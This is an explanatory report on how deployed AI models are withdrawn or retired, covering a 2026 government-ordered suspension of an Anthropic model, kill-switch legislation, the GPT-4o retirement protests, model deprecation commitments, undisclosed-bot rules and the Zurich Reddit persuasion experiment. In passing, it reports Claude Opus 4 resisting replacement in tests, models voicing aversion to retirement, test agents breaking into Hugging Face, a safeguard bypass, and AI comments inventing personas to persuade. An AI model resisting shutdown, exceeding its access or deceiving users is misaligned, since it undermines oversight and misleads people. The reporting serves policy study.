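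On the morning of Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Fable was still online when the deadline passed.

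The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it was an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone, including Americans. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

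Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the grounds. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government has never published its evidence or the directive. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously.

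Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to the public on July 1, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to quickly report serious ways around their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

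### Fast to carry out, unclear who decides

The episode is strong evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, even when it doesn't want to. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and it removed the model less than five hours after receiving the order, without needing the cooperation of any user or platform. It had resisted the officials' requests earlier that day, and it obeyed the order despite thinking it was wrong.

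The government had already decided on the withdrawal before these five hours began, so they are not comparable with the 16 hours that Tay and Grok stayed up. Anthropic's other models stayed online during the withdrawal, so people who had been asking Fable for advice could put the same questions to an older Claude.

Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If they build such controls, a similar order could leave a model running for every American. Export controls would then not stop a chatbot that was manipulating voters in the United States.

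The harder problem is deciding who should be able to stop a system, and on what evidence. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statute to grant that power and technical facts to justify its use. In June, a letter without specific reasons was enough to block a deployment. Acting that quickly would be valuable if a model were dangerous, but the same speed would be just as useful to an official who wanted to block a chatbot because of its political answers.

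The US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI delayed the general release under protest, although the government had not ordered it to and their agreements were voluntary.

Aviation has a more orderly procedure. In March 2019, after two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, without going to court. When it lifted the ban 20 months later, it published the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again. Fable's return followed similar steps, with a fix, a government test and a gradual reopening, but no law required them.

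### Who can order a stop under existing law

Perez surveyed forty documents that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make it possible to stop.

| Law | Main stopping rules |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Businesses must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it dangerous. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model. |
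| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content. Regulators can suspend the service. |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat. Regulators can order it to stop if the provider refuses to correct violations. |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. |
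| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a violation of its safety duties. |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can require the same. |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content. |

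The EU's power over general-purpose models is the most relevant to a large chatbot. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but only the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system may use it, not public authorities.

Most of these powers suit sudden, visible harm. A user who gradually hands decisions over to an assistant is not in imminent physical danger, and there may never be a serious incident to report. China's measures on human-like services cover the kind of product most likely to cause such dependence, but the trigger for stopping a service is a security threat or an uncorrected violation.

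In the United States, no law written for AI lets a public authority halt a running system. The executive order that Anthropic had allegedly failed to honour did not authorize the June directive. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, but their laws do not let the officials who receive the reports interrupt the model. Twelve states have passed companion chatbot laws that require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but not to end the conversation. California's PAUSE Act, which failed to become law, would have required a chatbot to stop replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator working for the operator had reviewed the exchange.

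American courts and agencies can still use general powers. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for instance, a person shown in a sexual image without their consent can require a platform to remove it within 48 hours. The platform must also try to find identical copies, but the Act does not require anyone to shut down the tool that made the image.

A court can order a company to stop a practice, but first someone has to realize they have been harmed and sue. Perez considers courts and agencies poorly suited to small harms spread across many people, the kind that subtle influence by a popular chatbot would cause.

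Courts can also overturn an order to stop, though the government may then issue another. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, a federal judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court later held that the second ban did not violate the judge's order, which had covered only the first.

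Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying or halting development and release, but not halting a model already in use. Microsoft's 2022 standard for its own products is more practical because it requires teams to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off. Teams must also state how long the change would take to reach every user, which any developer that relies on withdrawal as a safeguard ought to know.

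### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would create the missing federal power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers of the largest AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that these include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Under the bill, the department's order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company could ask for reconsideration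 within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for bringing a system back.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership.

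The bill might not have applied to either of the summer's main episodes. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. It also covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing and its provider earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Fable was three days old when the government acted, so it could have qualified only if regulators counted revenue from earlier Claude models. Even then, the department could have acted only after a qualifying incident, and Anthropic says nobody had shown it a bypass of Fable's safeguards that led to harm.

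## Retiring a model that its users want to keep

Anthropic withdrew Fable in under five hours because the government ordered it to. Developers remove far more models routinely, usually to free up computing capacity for newer models. This should be the easiest use of developer control, since the company chooses the date and nobody has to prove that the model is harmful. But when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that about a day later the company promised to bring it back.

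### How retirement works

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests for it return an error. Amazon and Google also run Claude models on their own services and set their own retirement dates, so a model may remain available on one service after it has been retired on another.

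A deployer such as the charity with the donation agent has to pick a new model and test it before the deadline. App users have less work to do and less choice. OpenAI told users in its release notes that ChatGPT would switch their old GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The switch keeps the channel open and changes only the model behind it, so someone who relies on ChatGPT in general may rely on it just as much afterward.

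Retiring a model doesn't require deleting its weights. A developer that keeps a copy can put the model back into service later.

Notice periods vary widely:

| Model | Removed from | Date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | ChatGPT | August 7, 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 3 | Claude API | January 5, 2026 | 189 days |
| GPT-4o, final removal | ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
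| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude API | November 30, 2026 | 61 days |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring models it has released publicly. OpenAI did not change its API when it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT, so businesses that had built products on the API were not affected.

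### GPT-4o leaves twice

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. On August 8, the day after the removal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users had it again, though free users did not, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

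In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could now switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected, including GPT-4o. Many of the users who had fought to keep GPT-4o objected to this too.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. Users had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a sub-menu for every new chat, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

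OpenAI had reasons besides low use for retiring GPT-4o. According to the same report, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that the company was also facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o.

More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, a host told him that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat, according to Fortune (2026). This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until April 3, when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT entirely.

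The API was a partial exception. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest fixed-date version was from November 2024, so users who moved to the API could not get quite the same model back.

### What the protesters wrote

Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, and more than half did neither clearly enough to count. One user mourned a persona called Rui, who they believed could not exist without GPT-4o.

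Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private grievances into demands for rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). The share was 52% among posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", but only 31 posts did. Talk of friendship and grief did not rise significantly in the same way. This suggests that a developer could avoid some of the anger, though probably not the grief, by giving users notice and a choice.

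Wu's study covers eight months, 38 languages and 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts. About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
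| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11% |

A post could be counted under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts. So far, one person has checked its categories for reasons on a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement. Nobody has completed the same checks for the other categories.

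Both studies describe campaigners. People who liked GPT-5, or who missed GPT-4o for a week and then forgot about it, had no reason to use the hashtag. The average account in Wu's data posted about ten times, so a small group of committed people could have written many of the posts.

### Attachment, a worse product or lost revenue?

Attachment and dissatisfaction explain why users complained, while lost revenue would explain why OpenAI listened. All three probably played a part in August.

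Some users complained about ordinary product problems, as they might with any software. GPT-5 was supposed to send each question to a suitable model, but the switching system broke on launch day. In a post quoted by Willison, Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a subscriber who had used different models for creative work, logic, research and writing, and who cancelled after losing them overnight.

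Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, six months after the launch. If such faults were the main cause, the campaign should have faded once OpenAI had fixed them and people had got used to the new models. The late peak points to attachment, or at least a lasting preference. OpenAI could help separate the two with a blind test, showing GPT-4o's users unlabelled replies from it and from a newer model set to a similar tone. If they reliably preferred GPT-4o's replies, they would be missing something in how it behaves. If they couldn't tell the difference but still wanted GPT-4o back, they would be attached to its name or to their history with it.

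*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to customers leaving. OpenAI restored the model only for paying users, which fits that explanation, but the company may just have been limiting the expense of serving free users. The best evidence would be OpenAI's record of cancellations in those few days, broken down by how people had used ChatGPT, and any forecast its executives saw before they decided.

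The February retirement provides a rough comparison. OpenAI went ahead despite a larger protest, but by then few paying customers still used GPT-4o, and keeping it had become a legal risk. The company's decisions seem to have followed the business stakes more closely than the amount of protest, though the better substitutes and the two weeks' notice may also have made it easier not to reverse the retirement.

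GPT-4o's part in the protest is harder to establish. Lai and Wu analysed what users posted publicly, not what the model had written to them in private, so neither study can show whether it encouraged anyone to campaign, though chat logs could. The model certainly contributed in a weaker sense, because people were defending the way it talked to them. OpenAI had partly trained it on user approval, as the April 2025 rollback revealed, and later admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of emotional dependency. Training a model to please people can lead them to defend it loyally, even if the model has no plan to bring this about.

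### Anthropic's promises to its retired models

In Anthropic's fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 showed signs of deliberately trying to avoid replacement. It argued for its continued existence, and when the testers left it no other option, its aversion to shutdown led it to misbehave. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, gives this as one reason to handle retirement more carefully. Its other reasons are the loss to research and to users who value a particular model, and the possibility, which it calls the most speculative, that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

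Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic responded with a support page that advises users to try the successor early and to let it search their past chats.

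Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app and to others on request through the API. In its interview, Opus 3 said it was at peace with retirement and wanted to share its "musings". Anthropic suggested a blog and planned at least three months of weekly essays. Staff read each essay and post it by hand, but they do not edit it and expect to block one only rarely.

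By December 2026 Anthropic had retired seven more models from its API and made no general promise of continued access. It retired Sonnet 4.5 on schedule despite petitions to save it. Opus 4.5 is due to follow on January 22, 2027. Anthropic says that it would ideally keep every model running, but that the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that one Claude model was still popular and earning money when Anthropic retired it, and that a foundation or a cloud provider could host old models cheaply. They also think stored weights preserve much less than they seem to, because the conversations, communities and working habits built around a model break up when it disappears and don't resume when somebody switches it back on.

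It is uncertain whether models mind any of this. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones significantly less so. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. They might also have learned in training to express less aversion, or they might really have less of it. Interviews are a poor way to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic accepts that a model's answers can depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company.

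### Does keeping the weights make retirement less final?

Campaigners can demand a model's return only while its weights exist, because a developer cannot restore a model it has deleted. Tessera and Janus, who oppose retirement, concede that bringing a model back under pressure teaches everyone that pressure works. They also describe the opposing argument that if companies retired models on schedule regardless of pressure, neither the models nor their supporters would gain anything by resisting. They reply that supporters could still use the political pressure to win other concessions.

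Access matters much more than storage for limiting a model's influence, because weights that nobody is running can't persuade anyone. The stored weights are also useful evidence if a court or researcher later wants to know what a harmful model did and why. If models do resist replacement partly because they expect to be lost for good, a credible promise to preserve them might make them easier to retire, although Anthropic has not shown that its promise has this effect.

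Opus 3 is a better example of a retirement that isn't final. Subscribers can still talk to it, and it gained a public newsletter. Anthropic checks every essay, so it has closer control over that channel than over ordinary chats. But Anthropic kept Opus 3 available partly because users loved it. If developers did this routinely, the models that people found hardest to give up would stay available.

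### What attached users change

GPT-4o's users delayed its retirement by 190 days but did not prevent it. During the delay, OpenAI also reduced the model's reach by limiting it to paying customers and moving some emotional conversations elsewhere. So far, users' attachment has made retirement slower and harder, but the developer can still carry it out.

A delay in retiring a harmful model can be serious. The people who kept paying for GPT-4o and picking it from a menu were probably among its most attached users, and so among those most exposed to the harms OpenAI was struggling to contain. The company therefore had a safety reason to act quickly, but it also had a commercial reason to wait, and it mostly waited for six months.

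Notice periods need not cause the same delay in an emergency. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that users deserve at least several months' warning, except when a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. Fable's users got no such warning in June 2026. A model that slowly makes people dependent is unlikely to qualify for the exception, so its users would have months to organize.

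## Platform rules on undisclosed bots and how they are enforced

When a developer retires a model, the operators of social media accounts that post its text can keep the accounts running with another model. The platform can close the accounts, but it needs a rule that they have broken and a way to detect the violation.

Few platforms ban bots outright, and many of their rules leave an account or post up instead of removing it. Some rules add a label telling readers that software runs the account or made the post. Others reduce its reach, which means the platform stops recommending it and fewer strangers see it. If the charity's donation agent identified itself as a bot, most of the rules on undisclosed bots would no longer apply to it, however persuasive its posts were.

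### What the platforms allow

X has some of the most detailed rules. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow a bot to post things like news and weather alerts and to reply to people who have shown they want to hear from it. A bot may not like posts automatically or reply to strangers because they used a certain keyword. Anyone who wants to run a bot that writes its replies with AI needs X's written approval first.

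X's *Developer Guidelines* also require the operator to turn on an "Automated" label, say in the bot's bio who runs it, and link it to an account that a person manages. Even an approved AI bot may not pose as a human. (The best-known bot on X is the company's own, Grok.)

X has built one of these rules into its software. Since February 2026, its API has blocked automated replies unless the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted the bot, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Operators can still try using software that controls a web browser and types replies into the site as a person would. X permanently suspends accounts for this, but only if it detects the automation.

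X's *About automated account labels* explains that the person who manages a bot switches its label on, so the label depends on that person's honesty. A missing label is therefore hardly any evidence that a person runs the account, though a label is good evidence that software does.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a similar system on March 25, 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land (2026) reports. Permitted bots have had an [App] label on their profiles since March 31, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit lets people write posts with AI, but each community's volunteer moderators can prohibit it.

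Instagram's newest rule covers accounts that feature AI-generated people. Clarke (2026), in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*, reports that the platform renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and began limiting the reach of these accounts if they don't use it. The rule can apply to an account that a human runs by hand, but it would not catch a fully automated account that never shows a face.

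On YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn, the recent measures are about what an account publishes more than who or what runs it. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, summarizes several of them:

| Platform | What the rule or measure covers | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| X | Automated accounts, especially AI-written replies | Label, with suspension for hidden bots |
| Reddit | Automated accounts | Label, with removal for spam and other violations |
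| Instagram | Profiles of AI-generated people | Label, with reduced reach for those that lack it |
| YouTube | Mass-produced videos with no human creative input | Removal of channels, loss of advertising income |
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated images, video and sound | Label |
| LinkedIn | Posts that users report as "AI slop" | Reduced reach |

Platform rules are most lenient on written persuasion. TikTok, for example, exempts AI-written scripts and captions from its labelling rule. A creator can read out a political speech that a chatbot wrote, and viewers will see no label as long as the face and voice are real.

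### What the law adds

California's bot disclosure act, which took effect in July 2019, was an early attempt to write such a rule into law. As passed, the act prohibits using a bot to deceive a Californian online about the bot's artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The act does not require platforms to find bots.

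The purposes listed in the act exclude many uses of undisclosed bots. The charity's agent would probably fall outside the act if it pretended to be a person while asking for donations, because a gift is not a commercial sale. A bot that spent a year changing people's views on immigration without mentioning an election would probably fall outside it too, unless a court could connect the bot's activity to a vote.

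Article 50 of the EU AI Act is broader. A company that provides an AI system for talking to people must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The article also requires disclosure of deepfakes and of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

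Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Gupta reports. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks to their output. The proposed delay did not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

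A law can punish an operator more severely than a platform can, and it applies on every platform. But regulators, like platforms, have difficulty finding bots whose operators ignore the rule. A well-documented example of such bots comes from a university.

### The University of Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view shifts gives a "delta" to the commenter who changed it. The community's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich broke this rule by posting such comments from 34 accounts.

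*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, describes the method. Software filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three versions of the system:

- The generic version saw only the post.
- The personalized version also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. A language model had made the guess from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
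- The community version was a GPT-4o model that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the winning reply was not harmful. One of the accounts then published it after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
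|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalized version's success rate put it in the 98th percentile of the community's most experienced debaters. The poster's profile may not have helped, though, since the generic version did almost as well without one.

### How far to trust the persuasion rates

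The rates come from 478 posts. The team commented on 1,061 but excluded the 583 that were later deleted. If posters who were harder to persuade were more likely to delete their posts or have them removed by moderators, excluding those posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is a success rate of 7.7%, about half the average of the three published rates but still nearly three times the human rate, so the advantage doesn't depend entirely on which posts the team left out.

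A more serious objection is that the prompt allowed the AI to invent a persona and past experiences, though it barred lies about facts and real events. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that posted "as a Black man" criticizing Black Lives Matter, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Willison suggests in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that debaters who can fabricate a life story may beat those who can't, whether they are humans or machines.

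Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments that Reddit had authorized the moderators to release. Invention was common: 43% of the comments claimed some identity, such as a profession or a nationality, and 65% appealed to personal experience. But compared with human comments in the same community, the AI's relied more on outside sources than on experience, which counts somewhat against Willison's explanation. His explanation could still be right, because a system, unlike an honest person, can invent an experience to suit the argument. A fairer test would have included a group of AI comments written under the same instructions but without permission to invent.

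The study also had no group of labelled AI comments, so it did not measure how much less persuasive the same comments would have been if readers had known that AI wrote them, which is the main thing one would want to know about a labelling rule.

In most of these threads the poster had asked for counterarguments, so the persuasion was not hidden. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment that did hide it. Participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. For a randomly chosen group, it quietly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

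These participants knew they were using a chatbot but did not know its purpose, so they would have learned nothing new from a bot label. Disclosure rules mostly cover a bot's identity, not its purpose. Fortunately, this evidence suggests that hiding an AI system's purpose makes it much less persuasive, at least on a subject that rarely comes up.

### How the experiment came out

Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other users without telling the account holder. The filters missed the other 13. According to the researchers, no user of r/ChangeMyView raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

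The accounts were hard for the filters to detect. If all 34 had been active throughout, 1,783 comments in four months would average about one comment per account every two or three days, well within what a keen human user might post. Catching 62% of such accounts is therefore a better result than it sounds, but it did not stop the experiment because the team had enough other accounts to continue.

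The researchers themselves told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the team's defence that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the community's rules, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible.

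Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about harm to the community, whose members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

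The researchers reasonably argued that paid volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from people arguing on their own time. This explains why they did not tell each poster, but not why they never asked the moderators, who had helped other research teams. The possibility that the moderators would refuse did not justify failing to ask them.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the work yielded important insights and posed minimal risks. Within days Reddit was considering legal action, and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

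### How platforms look for bots, and what each method reveals

After the experiment, Huffman announced in an update quoted by Social Media Today that Reddit would need to know whether its users were human, but would never need to know their names. In 2026, Reddit began checking accounts that seemed "fishy". It and other platforms can choose from several methods for checking whether a user is human.

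Behavioural signals require the least from users. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* mentions that Reddit looks at how quickly an account tries to write or post. This check exposes no new personal information, since the platform already records what its users do. An operator can get around it by slowing the bot down, as the Zurich team did with random delays. The check can also flag people who type fast, paste in text they wrote elsewhere or use software to schedule posts.

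Text detection uses only the words of a post to estimate whether AI wrote it. It too reveals nothing beyond what the user has posted. Short comments provide little evidence, and an operator can train a model to write like members of a particular community, as the Zurich team did. Even a perfect detector would be of limited use on Reddit because it would also flag people who used AI to write their posts, which Reddit allows.

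In a liveness check, the user must prove that a living person is present. On X, the user submits a selfie video or unlocks the device with Face ID or Touch ID, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). X also plans to accept a hand wave in front of the camera. A selfie video gives the platform a recording of the user's face. Face ID reveals much less, because the phone does the comparison and sends the app only the result.

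People can fool camera checks with printed photographs, videos played on a screen or 3D masks, according to Ping Identity, which sells such checks. It also warns that deepfakes can pass tests that ask the user to blink or turn their head. Didit, another vendor, cautions that a recording with no sign of tampering does not prove that a person was in front of the camera.

Identity documents reveal the most about a user, usually including a name and date of birth. Reddit prefers to avoid them but may have to ask for them in Britain, Australia and some American states because of age verification laws, according to a TechCrunch report reposted on longform.social. Criminals can use forged or stolen documents. Some users may also have no valid document, or have a good reason not to connect their name to what they post, such as an abusive former partner.

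One of Meta's checks compares a video selfie with the photos on the user's profile. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that the company converts each face into numbers, checks whether they match and then deletes the numbers. This helps return a stolen account to its owner, but it does less to establish that the owner is a real person, since someone who generated the profile photos with AI might be able to generate a matching selfie.

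Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish that each user is a different person without revealing who they are. The best known is World ID, from a company Sam Altman co-founded. It scans people's eyes with a device called an orb and gives each person one digital credential. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit was considering it. For now Reddit relies on methods such as Face ID and passkeys (login keys stored on a device). A passkey shows that someone controls a device, but it doesn't establish that each account belongs to a different person, because one person can own several devices.

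World ID would make it harder for one operator to run thousands of accounts if the platform accepts each credential only once. The operator could still pay other people to let it use their credentials. Users have to trust the company with a scan of their eyes, and people who live far from an orb cannot join.

Even when they can't be forged, checks that ask for a person show only that someone was present at the time, not that a person writes the posts. The Zurich researchers checked every comment before it went out, so a real human was behind all 34 accounts. Any of them could have scanned their face with a phone when Reddit asked and then let the AI keep writing. The check would have taken them time, and a limit of one account per person would have forced a small team to find more people. People who openly use their own accounts to publish what an AI writes would pass without deceiving anyone.

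### Why an accurate detector still flags millions of people

With bot detectors, as with classifiers for manipulative replies, even occasional false alarms add up when the target is rare. As an invented example, suppose a platform has 500 million accounts, 2% of which are undisclosed bots, and its detector flags 95% of the bots and 1% of the people.

| | Bots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 million | 490 million |
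| Flagged | 9.5 million | 4.9 million |
| Not flagged | 0.5 million | 485.1 million |

About a third of the 14.4 million flagged accounts belong to people, so if the platform banned every flagged account, it would wrongly remove about one person for every two bots.

As bots get rarer, a larger share of flagged accounts belongs to people. If only 0.2% of accounts were bots, the same detector would flag 950,000 bots and about 5 million people, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be human. A platform that removes most of its bots therefore needs a more accurate detector to keep that share from growing.

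This is a good reason to follow a flag with a liveness check instead of a ban. Suppose that 98% of the flagged people pass the check, and that 20% of the flagged bots also pass because their operators use deepfakes or take the test themselves. The platform would then wrongly exclude 98,000 people instead of 4.9 million. But 1.9 million flagged bots would stay on the platform, along with the half million that were never flagged, for a total of 2.4 million. The remaining bots would also tend to be the ones whose operators put in the most effort, and those may be the most influential.

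The 98% is probably too high. Some people will never see the request, and others will refuse to send a video of their face to a social media company.

### Enforcement in 2026

In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. Bier wrote that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" went against X's mission. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes one user who approved of the removal but suspected that millions of these accounts remained.

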